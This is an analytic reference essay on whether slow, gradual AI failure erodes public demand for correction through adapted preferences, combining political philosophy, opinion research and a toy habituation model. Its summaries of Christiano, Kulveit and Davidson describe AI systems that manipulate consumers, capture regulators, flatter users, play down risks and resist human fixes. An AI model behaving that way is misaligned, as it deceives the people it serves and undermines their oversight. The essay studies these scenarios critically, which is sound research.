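# Adapted preferences and the loss of public demand to correct slow AI failure

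## Slow AI failure, adapted preferences and how publics correct mistakes

Slow AI failure is a gradual loss of human control or welfare, with no single moment of disaster, caused by many AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. In the better-known picture of AI catastrophe, one powerful system surprises its makers and quickly gains power over everyone. Many people find the slow version less alarming because society would have years to notice the problem and fix it. Governments eventually made meatpacking, steamboats and aviation safer without having to foresee every accident.

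That reassurance relies on political feedback, in which people notice a harm, demand a change, and officials respond. One objection is that the demand may not last. People's wants change with their circumstances, and if they come to like or need what AI systems supply, they may stop asking for regulation or reversal while the harm is still growing. This objection combines ideas from AI safety, political philosophy and the study of public opinion.

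### Two accounts of slow failure

The standard account of slow AI failure is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that machine learning does well on any goal that people can measure easily over a short period, because a system can try many strategies and keep whichever scores best. A system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Reported crime and reported life satisfaction are likewise easier to measure than actual crime and how good people's lives are. Institutions already favour what they can count, and Christiano expects machine learning to push them much further that way.

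In the story Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", corporations at first profit by serving consumers, but eventually most of their profit comes from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Police forces drive down complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. For a while people see these problems and repair the measures. But the system grows too complex for people to repair by reasoning, so they leave the repairs to trial and error too, and in the end millions of optimising systems work against any large attempt at a fix.

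He also gives reasons why nobody stops it. There may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". Populist movements may push hard for reform, but he expects them to be badly directed. A state that seriously slows AI down will fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Educated opinion stays divided, with some reason, because people do get richer for a while and the early stages look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

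Christiano gives no data for this and attaches no probability to it, and he remarks that none of the concerns in the post are new. It is also worth being clear about what the story leaves out. His public still dislikes where things are going. Many people have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong", and they fail because they can't tell what to change and because the forces against them are strong. That they might stop minding is a further step, which Christiano does not take. (The second half of his post, "going out with a bang", concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves and ends in sudden breakdown, so it falls outside slow failure in the present sense.)

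*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It suggests that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems have always needed people to run them, and that AI may remove this need.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century, so people have economic influence as both buyers and workers. If AI does the work, money will no longer go mainly to workers, so they will have less influence as buyers too. In culture, ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities. AI systems that make and spread culture themselves would weaken that safeguard. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Those that live on oil revenue need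 their citizens less and tend to answer to them less, and a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in much the same position.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the loss of human influence and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because the companies that gain from replacing people will spend some of the gains on shaping policy and public opinion. They also describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people gradually lose influence but suffer very little, because they stay wealthy, crime falls and public services improve. Christiano's story assumes that developers fail to align AI with human intentions, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each individual system would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

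The paper measures an institution's alignment by how far it satisfies what humans want, so an institution could do well on that measure by changing what humans want. The paper acknowledges this problem, noting that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, and replies that one can still ask how a given culture affects human welfare. That is true, but welfare then has to mean something other than satisfied wants, and philosophers have argued about that for decades.

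### Adapted preferences

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster asks why satisfied wants should be the test of a just society when circumstances may have shaped those wants. He calls preferences adaptive when people form them by adjusting their aspirations to their possibilities. His central example is the fable of a starving fox who cannot reach ripe grapes on a high trellis and declares them too green. By the test of satisfied wants, the fox loses nothing if someone shuts him out of the vineyard, since he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so it is hard to justify shutting him out by pointing to his preferences.

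The fox's wants change through a causal mechanism that operates, as Elster puts it, "behind his back", whereas a Stoic or a Buddhist may set out to want less as a deliberate form of character-building. If wants adapt without limit, any policy will end up satisfying them, so trying to give people what they want no longer helps officials choose a policy.

The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his description of someone "ill-fed, undernourished, unsheltered and ill" who still scores high on happiness, having learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". Sen took this as a reason to reject happiness as the measure of how well a person's life is going. His explanation differs slightly from Elster's. Qizilbash (2007), in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*, points out that the people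 Sen describes adapt partly because they need to survive, whereas Elster's fox is escaping a frustration.

In "Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options", a chapter of *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India. They were severely malnourished and their village had no reliable clean water, yet before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Officials could not have judged the harm from the women's earlier silence, and the women began to demand improvements once they had something to compare their lives with.

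Another of her cases is easy to confuse with this one because neither produces a protest. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage, which she seems to have thought painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. She had no sense that it violated her rights or that complaining had a point. This is closer to resignation, where people still object to something but no longer act because action seems useless. The two cases should respond to different remedies. A resigned person needs a reason to think that acting will work, while the women in Andhra Pradesh first had to see their situation as a bad one.

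Critics accuse feminists who use the idea of adapted preferences of telling real women what is good for them, and Nussbaum takes the charge seriously enough to reject the view that people's actual desires count for nothing. The mixed evidence is another reason for caution. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds chose to stay in full-time education when they could. But she also cites David Clark's judgement, from development studies, that the evidence gives "only limited support" to the adaptation argument. She also repeats the philosopher Serene Khader's warning that observers may mistake a real constraint, or a sensible trade-off, for a warped desire. People who say that users of AI companions don't really want them could make the same mistake.

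Khader defines an adapted preference as one that conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, that arose in conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person would not have formed in better ones. For AI, it is more useful to define it more loosely, as a preference that has shifted to fit what is available or supplied and that the person would not have had under other conditions. This definition drops the claim about flourishing, so whether an adapted preference is bad for the person remains a separate question.

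The words "or supplied" matter because AI is more likely to give people a new want than to make them give one up, as the fox does with the grapes. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, describes the paradigm case as scaling desires back to what is probable or at least possible. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons*, describe people adjusting to poor outcomes by raising the value of what they have as well as lowering the value of the alternatives. But someone who has talked to an AI companion every evening for a year has an acquired want, a desire for a product that comes from using it, rather than a more favorable view of a poor outcome. Losing the product would now feel like a harm.

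The two kinds of preference have different political effects. People who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides the grapes are sour, won't campaign for it, but they won't stop others from pursuing it either. People who have acquired a new want have something to defend. Kulveit and colleagues already see some people working, in their own interest, to reduce the stigma on romantic relationships with AI. Acquired wants aren't suspect in themselves. For example, nobody missed recorded music before it existed, but hardly anyone would call the love of it a deformed preference.

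### The public as a thermostat

How a change in wants reaches policy is a question for political science, and one widely used model is simple enough to write on one line. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposes that the public's demand for more or less of a policy is the gap between the level it prefers and the level it has:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the preferred level of policy, P is the current level, and R is the relative preference, which opinion polls usually measure when they ask whether government does too much or too little. Respondents can only judge by what they believe is happening, so P is in practice the perceived level. If R is positive, people want more. As officials supply more, P rises and R shrinks, until P reaches P* and people stop asking for more. If officials overshoot, R turns negative and people ask for less.

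Wlezien tested this on US polls and budget decisions from 1977 to 1991. He measured R as net support for more spending, the share who said "too little" minus the share who said "too much". The model fitted defence well. A 1% rise in real defence appropriations went with a fall of about 2.7 points in net support, and the model accounted for 84% of the year-to-year variation, though over only 15 years. It fitted social spending less well. The public barely reacted to appropriations for particular programmes such as education or health, and reacted weakly to the total, by about 0.18 points per 1%. Wlezien attributes the difference to people hearing a lot about the defence budget and little about the others. His later work with Stuart Soroka is consistent with this. They report in the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left* that the public gets the signal it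 responds to from newspaper and television coverage.

This is a hopeful finding about democracy, and it gives the reassurance about slow failure a mechanism, but it also shows how that mechanism could fail. Suppose that on some scale of strictness the public wants AI rules at 70 and has them at 50, so R is 20 and politicians feel pressure to tighten them. R falls to zero if the rules rise to 70, but also if the public's preferred level drifts down to 50, or if people wrongly come to believe that the rules are already at 70. A poll asking whether there is too much or too little regulation would give the same result in all three cases. If acquired wants pull the preferred level down to 40, the public will demand looser rules than it has.

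Wlezien writes that the preferred temperature "itself can change". In his data, demand for defence spending rose as Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union rose. Because he measured that dislike separately, he could tell whether the public was satisfied with policy or had changed what it wanted. AI has no settled equivalent of this measure, and no one publishes a yearly figure for how much control people have over AI systems. The evidence from the social programmes suggests that a public that rarely hears about a policy hardly adjusts its demands in response.

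### The case that slowness gives time

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most developed case that AI's effects will arrive slowly. It argues that people, firms and institutions must change their habits before a technology has large effects, which limits its spread: "Diffusion occurs over decades, not years." Factories gained little productivity from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. For AI, the essay cites a finding that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The work-hours figure is more than two years old and excludes leisure and companionship, where people need to reorganise much less before a product becomes part of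 their lives.

When AI spreads slowly, regulators have time to learn. New curbs such as circuit breakers followed the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently. Its feeds run on a kind of AI, competition made them more aggressive, and regulators were slow to act. People can usually trace the harm from a car failure to the product, but harm from social media is extremely hard to attribute, and the research remains contested. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some AI applications to resemble transport and others social media, and they concede that regulators could act too late if adoption is very rapid. They consider the gradual, accumulating harms of AI extremely serious, though unlikely to be existential.

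Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, also finds gradual change reassuring, though his forecast is very different. His rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), assume superhuman AI that ends human wages, which goes much further than Narayanan and Kapoor do. He argues that the danger of an AI takeover or a coup may become apparent only when it is too late, and that powerful actors will be pushing to bring one about. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, should become easier to understand once its early effects are visible, and by then people could respond far better than they could now, with help from powerful AI. He concludes that work on the problem can wait. He adds that if everyone were losing out badly, everyone would have an enormous incentive to fix it.

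Davidson also argues that culture can correct mistakes. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, those who use it well will visibly flourish, and others will copy those who flourish. This needs no legislation, but it does need people to keep recognising flourishing when they see it. A shifted baseline, meaning a changed sense of what is normal, would weaken that ability.

He then tries to build the strongest version of the view he doubts. He finds it more convincing than he expected, though still less worrying than AI systems or humans seizing power on purpose. In this version, some 20 frontier AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and deploying somewhat misaligned AI brings large advantages. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. They decide that it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on the systems' own ends, and they claim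 not to care what happens in 20 years. Most prefer assistants that play down the risks, and they dismiss rigorous studies showing that those assistants reason worse. A shrinking minority still wants the truth and can still buy it. Sellers make their products subtly more addictive and flattering, and they invest less in honesty because customers care less about it. Developers do less and less research into what people are losing, because the findings would make them look bad.

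## The argument that slowness gives less time, and the objections to it

In Davidson's strongest version of the view he doubts, people lose their appetite for the information that would alarm them. His story is one case of a more general argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A society corrects a slow harm only when enough people demand a correction.
2. People demand a correction only while they feel a gap between what they have and what they want.
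3. The things that AI systems supply change what people want.
4. When circumstances change slowly, people's wants have time to change with them.
5. Therefore, public demand for a correction can fall while the harm grows.

If the argument is right, slow AI failure gives society less time to correct it, not more, because people would spend the extra years getting used to the harm. But each premise has exceptions.

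Officials sometimes act with little public demand. Food inspectors can close dirty kitchens without public pressure because they enforce laws passed generations ago in response to public anger. So the premise that correction needs public demand is most plausible for corrections that require a new law or take away something people or companies already have.

The premise about a felt gap is too narrow if it covers only gaps in a person's own life. Well-fed people campaign against hunger, and people press governments about dangers that haven't arrived yet, because they compare the world with the way they think it should be. For public demand for correction to disappear, those ideals would also have to change, which is a much bigger shift than coming to like a product.

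Much recent writing supports the premise that supply changes wants, though most of it is theoretical. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that economists can't safely measure welfare by people's choices when AI systems shape those choices. A platform may learn which emotional states keep people engaged, tailor its persuasion to each, and make leaving psychologically difficult. An AI assistant may do exactly what a person asks while leaving that person less and less able to revise the request. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) goes further and predicts "preference inversion". On this theory, people who rely on AI to search, navigate and put their thoughts into words find it harder and less comfortable to do these things unaided. In advanced cases they experience the dependence as a preference, and so may not want their old abilities back.

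*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, comes closer to evidence of adapted preferences. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that the researchers had flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The researchers suggest that this may reveal a weakness in training assistants on short-term approval, or may reflect a robust human desire to defer. But a high rating shows only that people liked the conversation, not that AI made them like it, and a desire to defer could be much older than chatbots.

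People who lose something over twenty years have to compare the present with an old memory, which makes the loss harder to notice than an overnight one. But journalists, researchers and campaigners have the same twenty years to draw attention to it. The argument also requires people's wants to fall about as fast as conditions worsen. If wants fall more slowly, people feel a widening gap between what they want and what they have, and they complain more.

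Kulveit and colleagues are hard to cite in support of this argument. They describe how society has "slowly and painfully" grown more aware of spam, online radicalisation and addiction to social media, which they compare to developing antibodies. They fear that AI will speed up cultural change until these defences can't keep pace. In that passage, the danger comes from fast change, because slower change gives society time to adapt. So the argument needs a harm that builds slowly while people's tastes change quickly. This is possible, since a person can come to love a new product in weeks while its effect on institutions takes decades. But it is a more specific claim than "slow change is hard to notice".

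### How writers on AI make the argument

Kulveit and colleagues supply one part of this argument, the claim that culture shapes what people want. Their example is the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a central source of a good life, which many past cultures would have found wrong or incomprehensible. The example also counts against treating every such change as a loss, since few people who value freedom think their ancestors harmed them by learning to value it.

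Kulveit and colleagues also expect protest to weaken for a reason unrelated to what people want. A state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it puts pressure on officials. In that case people could want a change as much as ever and still not get it.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, states the conclusion more boldly and calls it the reflexivity problem. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting. Culture is different, he argues, because it shapes the preferences that people use to evaluate it. A cultural shift caused by AI would feel like a change in what they want, so they might never feel the loss that leads people to resist. He concludes that elections, boycotts and public consultations can't be enough, and that rules have to be in place beforehand.

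Sahoo is inconsistent about how strong this claim is. In one place he writes that cultural drift "may never trigger" a feeling of loss, and in another he says flatly that people can't recognise it. His own evidence counts against the stronger version. He cites social media algorithms as proof that machine selection of content can radicalise politics and erode trust within a decade. Whether or not he is right, people have argued about those effects in public for years, so they did notice this cultural change. The weaker version, that some people won't feel a loss that others see clearly, is more plausible, but it leaves open how many people that would be.

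In a separate paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), Sahoo says that a stable state of human irrelevance would be "invisible because it would be gradual". The mechanism there is different. Institutions come to treat human deliberation as a slow and expensive step and skip it more and more often, and the experts who could have challenged the machines' decisions leave or lose their standing. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity to contest decisions falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with formal channels for challenging decisions and some attention reserved for high-impact problems. No government run by superhuman AI exists to provide data for such a model, so the figures illustrate his argument but don't support it. Here too, the public may still want change, but it has lost the means to get it.

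Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most concrete account of how the people who still see the problem clearly become a minority. Some of them dislike what AI is doing, so they deploy less of it and start fewer companies, and their share of wealth shrinks. Others join in and come to share the majority's beliefs. Most people hear the remaining critics' warnings as attacks on their own status, and if society votes on how to use its resources, the critics are outvoted.

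He doesn't quite believe it. Radical cultural change often happens because an older generation dies, and he doesn't expect that to happen in the future he has in mind, so people would remember how things used to be. He also thinks that AI will have to be truthful wherever users can check it, that this truthfulness may spread to other topics, and that staff at AI companies will have strong reasons to want honest systems for themselves. People with access to such a system could ask it whether things were getting worse. The story holds only if most people don't want to ask, or prefer a product that gives a soothing answer.

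### Power over what people want

Political scientists had a version of this dispute long before modern AI. In his 1961 study of New Haven, Robert Dahl measured power by recording who won when people openly disagreed about a decision. He found that different groups won on different issues, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that the powerful can also keep a complaint from ever becoming an issue. But their approach still required a complaint, because they thought an observer couldn't otherwise tell real agreement from enforced agreement.

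Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (second edition, 2005), calls that a mistake. He argues that the most effective use of power is to stop people from having grievances, by shaping what they notice and want. People may accept their position because they can't imagine another, because it seems natural and unchangeable, or because they have come to value it. He calls this the third dimension of power; the first two are winning open disputes and controlling the agenda.

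In an encyclopedia entry, Lukes (2012) allows that the powerful may help to shape other people's wants without intending to or even realizing it. This makes his account easier to apply to AI. A company that adjusts a chatbot to whatever its users rate highly could change those users' wants without intending any political effect.

However, Lukes is describing domination, which works against people's interests, so he has to say what their interests are apart from what they currently want. He accepts that any answer will be morally and politically contestable. Writers on AI face the same difficulty, because unless they can describe the harm without relying on what people want, they have no basis for saying that a public that likes its AI systems is being harmed.

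The political scientist James Scott made the best-known reply, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He studied slaves, serfs, untouchables and others under harsh rule, and concluded that people who look content are usually pretending. Away from their masters, they express dissent through gossip, songs, jokes and religion. In an essay on everyday resistance, Scott also counts foot-dragging and false compliance as politics. He rejects both the "thick" theory that quiet subjects believe in the values that justify their position and the "thin" theory that they believe only that it is inevitable. He notes that slave and peasant uprisings happen often and nearly always fail, so if such people misjudge their chances, they are too hopeful.

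If Scott's account held everywhere, quiet acceptance of AI would hide widespread objection, which people might voice if they got the chance. Lukes replies that Scott took his evidence mainly from places where coercion was open and severe. Scott himself thinks that coercion "virtually inoculates the complier against willing compliance", because someone who complies under a large threat or for a large reward doesn't need to find a good reason for it. Lukes doubts that this is obviously true. If it is true, an employee whose boss insists on AI can use it every day and go on resenting it, but someone who drifts into long evenings with an AI companion for small pleasures has more need to believe that the evenings are good. Hidden objection would then be more likely at work than at home, where acceptance would more often be sincere.

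Lukes claims that dissembling is one response among many, not that Scott's peasants secretly consented. He also claims that consent, resignation and pretence can exist side by side in the same group and even in the same person. Scott made a similar concession about John Gaventa's study of Appalachian miners. We therefore need to know why people are quiet, not just how many are, to settle the matter.

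### Four ways for demand to fail

People may stop pressing for a correction because of a shifted baseline, an acquired want, resignation or preference falsification. For example, four people might live in a town where AI systems have taken over most of the local council's work. One moved there recently and assumes that councils have always worked like this. Another loves the council's chatbot and would be upset to lose it. A third dislikes the arrangement but stopped going to meetings after three petitions failed. The fourth also dislikes it but says she likes it, because her employer sells the system. None of them votes for a change at the next council election, so the result doesn't show how their reasons differ.

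| Route | What has changed | Is it an adapted preference? | What might bring demand back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted baseline | The person's idea of what is normal | Yes, if the person now wants less as a result | A clear comparison with how things were or could be |
| Acquired want | The person's desires | Yes | A good substitute, or something the person values more |
| Resignation | The person's belief that acting will help | No | Evidence that action can succeed |
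| Preference falsification | What the person says in public | No | Safety in speaking, or news that others agree |

Only the newcomer and the chatbot's admirer have adapted preferences, and the newcomer's case depends on how he reacts to learning how the council used to work. If he objects, he was silent only because he lacked information and his underlying wants are intact, but if he doesn't mind, his preference has shifted. Nussbaum's women in Andhra Pradesh were somewhere in between, because a government programme gave them both information and a new way of looking at their lives.

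A shifted baseline or an acquired want closes the gap between the policy people want and the policy they have, which drives Wlezien's thermostat. A resigned person still wants a different policy and will tell a pollster so, which means a poll will overstate the pressure on officials. A person who falsifies her preference also wants a different policy but may hide this from the pollster, in which case the poll will understate the pressure officials would face if it became safe to speak.

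One route can also lead to another. Scott rejects the suggestion that if people wear a mask for long enough, their faces grow to fit it, but Lukes sees no reason to treat wearing the mask and being changed by it as alternatives. Someone who gives up on petitions may, after some years, find it easier not to mind. That is a move from "no" to "yes" in the table, and it makes early resignation more serious than it looks.

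### Would people really put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that societies would resist gradual disempowerment. He complains that scenarios of it, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, leave out feedback that would hold the problem back, so their societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies, he says, have usually fought. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, film and television writers have gone on strike over AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison the data that companies use for training. He attributes such resistance to reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that one feels slipping away. He imagines "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" forming opposing political blocs.

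Some of this is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and revolution as forces that have kept societies in line, and they argue that AI will weaken these forces. But Jedlička is right that they say little about organised conflict, and a scenario in which nobody organises isn't very believable.

The better reply to Jedlička is that reactance starts only when people perceive a threat to a freedom they value, and a product that offers patient company at any hour seems to add a freedom. Jedlička grants that some people will come to prefer AI companionship to human relationships, and that people whose livelihoods depend on AI may defend it as a bloc. He also grants that failed revolts can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out. He cites the economist Timur Kuran on how hard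 revolutions are to foresee. People hiding their objections would help to explain this difficulty, but a revolt after lock-in, when there is no practical way to reverse course, comes too late to correct anything.

An important part of his objection still holds. People don't come to like being unemployed. When AI takes a person's job, the loss is obvious, and that person may get little of the pleasure AI provides. The argument from adapted preferences is strongest where the same people get both the gratification and the harm, as with companions and feeds, and it is weak where some people enjoy the product and others are harmed by it.

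Davidson's objection that people will copy those who visibly flourish is harder to answer. In a comment on the notes, Jan Kulveit replies that Davidson treats consumers' preferences as given, when culture largely sets them. He notes that anonymous social media accounts with almost no money can influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answers that humans will own the AI systems that make the culture, and that people ruined by a bad habit will lose influence. The exchange leaves the question open. Ownership is weak protection, since people who own websites already fill them with clickbait that they wouldn't want their own children to read. But imitation has generally steered people away from habits that visibly wreck lives.

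Copying works when the harm falls on the person who adopts the habit, soon enough for others to see it. But in Davidson's own dark story, a person who hands more decisions to a somewhat misaligned AI gains wealth relative to the neighbours, while humanity as a whole loses a little control. People who copy whoever is doing best will then copy the behaviour that does the damage. So his objection works well for compulsive use of AI products but poorly for a shared loss of control, which imitation could make worse.

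People who predict disasters may consistently underestimate how hard others will try to avoid them, a tendency the researcher Stefan Schubert named "sleepwalk bias". On this view, Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert revolution, and many people expected computers to fail at the start of the year 2000. Schubert suggests that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and because people confuse a warning about what will happen if nobody acts with a forecast of what will happen. He thinks people who worry about catastrophe should suspect themselves of exaggerating, though he doesn't claim that societies never sleepwalk.

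That is good advice, but a list of averted disasters is weak evidence against this argument. Engineers working on the year-2000 problem had a date and a list of faulty programs. The argument about AI concerns cases where people don't come to see the situation as a disaster, so the effort that Schubert rightly expects never begins. The record of disasters is also incomplete, because a society that gets used to a loss won't count it among the disasters it failed to prevent. Many Americans today don't know that chestnut trees once filled their eastern forests, and few would think to name the trees' disappearance as a disaster. These omissions make people look better at avoiding disasters than they are, though nobody knows how much better because no one has drawn a fair sample.

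### What could prove the argument wrong

That last reply is open to the objection that no evidence could count against it, because it treats protest as a sign that correction works and the absence of protest as a sign that people have adapted. In the 1960s, the political scientist Nelson Polsby made this complaint about theories of class. If a researcher may assign "real" interests to a group and attribute any disagreement from its members to false consciousness, nothing they do can disprove the theory. Lukes answers that claims about people's interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. That answer is only as good as the hypotheses, which someone has to state in advance.

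So neither public silence nor a researcher's opinion of what people ought to want can serve as the evidence. The argument needs a harm that someone can measure without asking people whether they mind. It also needs predictions that could turn out false, and it makes at least four.

1. *Public attention to a slow harm fades while the harm persists.* If searches, complaints or news coverage keep pace with a harm that has its own independent measure, then people are noticing it, and the step from slow change to altered wants is in trouble. A fall in attention alone wouldn't prove that wants had changed, because bored or resigned people also stop searching.

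2. *A gratifying supply lowers political demand.* Suppose that some people get a pleasing new source of entertainment and otherwise similar people don't. The people who got it should vote less, protest less or ask less of politicians. If they ask for as much as the others or more, then the central causal claim is wrong, at least for products of that kind. Newspapers or broadcasts that inform people as well as amusing them might push the other way, so the content matters.

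3. *Support for regulating AI falls as use of AI grows.* The simplest test compares the two over time. It is easy to misread, since people who already like AI use more of it, and a gap between users and non-users might have existed from the start. Support could also fall because governments had passed the rules that people wanted, just as demand for defence spending fell after the budget rose. The prediction fails if use spreads widely while support for regulation holds steady or climbs.

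4. *The people who still object lack the means to force a change.* This concerns the consequence of adaptation. A society might adapt almost completely and still correct its course if a small, organised group had votes, money, a court case or a strike that officials couldn't ignore. The prediction fails wherever a dissenting minority wins against a contented majority, and especially where it wins against a product that the majority enjoys.

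The prediction about regulation is the most direct test for AI itself, but it is also the easiest for a defender of the argument to explain away. If support for regulation stays high, the defender can say that adaptation hasn't started yet, or that people haven't yet got what would win them over. That reply is reasonable once, but to avoid returning to the kind of unfalsifiable theory Polsby criticised, the defender has to say roughly how much use, over how many years, should be enough to move opinion. Each year in which use grows and support doesn't fall should then count against the claim.

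## A simple model of harm, habituation and public demand

The argument about slow failure depends on how fast a harm grows and how fast people get used to it. The small model below can show when the argument's conclusion follows and when it doesn't. It is an illustration built for this reference, not a published estimate. Nobody has measured its quantities for AI, so the pattern of the results matters more than the exact years.

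Let H be the amount of harm, starting from zero, and let B be the baseline, the amount of harm that people regard as normal. The baseline follows the harm:

dB/dt = λ(H − B)

The number λ (lambda) sets how quickly people adjust. At λ = 0.2 a year, if the harm stopped growing, people would get used to half of what still bothered them in about three and a half years. That speed is a guess, but it is compatible with the data in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019), which suggest that people judge whether weather is normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

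People notice the felt gap, G = H − B, and demand a correction when G exceeds a threshold θ (theta), set to 10 here. The felt gap corresponds to R in Wlezien's thermostat, except that in this model the public's standard drifts towards current conditions.

Lock-in occurs when H reaches K, which is 100 here. It can happen without any loss of legal power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the authority and physical access to switch a system off and still find it very hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative. Lock-in may also be abrupt. In the simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people keep most of their own competence until AI capability reaches about 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1, and lose it fastest at around 0.85.

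### Steady growth

Suppose that harm grows by the same amount r every year, so that H = rt. Each year the felt gap widens by r and narrows by λG as people adjust, which gives dG/dt = r − λG. If the gap starts at zero, the solution is:

G = (r/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

The term in brackets rises from 0 towards 1, so the gap never exceeds r/λ. With λ = 0.2, that limit is five years of harm. People eventually compare the present with conditions about five years earlier, however long the harm has been building.

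Demand therefore appears only if r/λ is greater than θ, that is, if r is greater than the critical rate λθ, which is 2 a year here. When r is above this rate, demand appears at t = −(1/λ) ln(1 − λθ/r), and lock-in comes at t = K/r.

| Harm added each year (r) | Ceiling on the felt gap (r/λ) | Year demand appears | Year of lock-in | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
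| 10 | 50 | 1.1 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 | 25 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 10 | never | 50 | none |

The first three rows support Narayanan, Kapoor and Davidson. As harm slows, the time people have to act grows from under two years to more than twenty. In the last row, lock-in is 50 years away, but nobody ever asks for a correction.

The time available drops abruptly between the last two rows. As r falls, it grows to a peak of about 33 years at r = 2.2, which is 10% above the critical rate, but at exactly 2 it is zero. A society that has chosen to slow a harm, and has gained time with each slowdown, would get no warning from that experience that one more would remove the demand altogether.

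Harm can also grow too fast for political feedback to correct it. If a government needs five years to turn public demand into a working law, any harm that grows by more than about 18 a year reaches lock-in before the law takes effect. On these numbers, political feedback works only for rates between 2 and 18. Research on tipping points mostly concerns change that is too fast. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie 2023) uses "critical rate" for the speed above which an outside pressure pushes a system into a different state. The danger from habituation is at the other end of the range, where harm grows by less than 2 a year.

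Nerve cells illustrate this better than the usual story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils, since modern biologists say that a real frog gets out if it can. A quick rise in voltage across the membrane makes a nerve cell fire, but if the voltage rises slowly enough, the firing threshold rises too, and the voltage can go well past the usual threshold without the cell firing. Kulveit and colleagues quote Kasirzadeh's 2024 version of the frog story for AI, a "boiling frog scenario" in which small risks accumulate until some event sets off an irreversible collapse.

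### When use raises the threshold

So far the model has only included people getting used to the harm. Someone with an acquired want also has something to lose from a correction, so the gap must be wider before that person demands one. To represent this, let the threshold rise by half a point a year as use of the product spreads, so that θ = 10 + 0.5t, and keep r at 4.

With a fixed threshold, demand appeared in year 3.5 and lasted until lock-in in year 25. With the rising threshold, it appears around year 5 and disappears around year 19. The gap is still widening slightly then, but it is close to its ceiling of 20, and the threshold has caught up with it. Even when demand is strongest, around year 10, the gap is only about 2 points above the threshold. Politicians who expected that year's protests to die down eventually would be correct.

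The rising threshold increases the critical rate from 2 to about 3.5, so some harms that people would have noticed in time now provoke no demand. It also makes demand temporary for rates between about 3.5 and 4.3. At higher rates, lock-in comes before the threshold can catch up.

Delaying lock-in helps less when the threshold is rising. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their skills and tested procedures for switching over, all of which make an AI system easier to turn off. In the model, these measures raise K. Doubling K to 200 gives people 25 more years to act on their demand if the threshold is fixed, but if it is rising, those years come after the demand has gone. The fallback systems would still be valuable because a government could use them without public demand, but they wouldn't bring that demand back.

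Tolerance can also rise without anyone liking the product more. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a lock-in model in which handing work to AI saves effort and becomes more convenient as others do the same. As more people do it, undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the results. Here the threshold rises because users can no longer see the errors they would object to.

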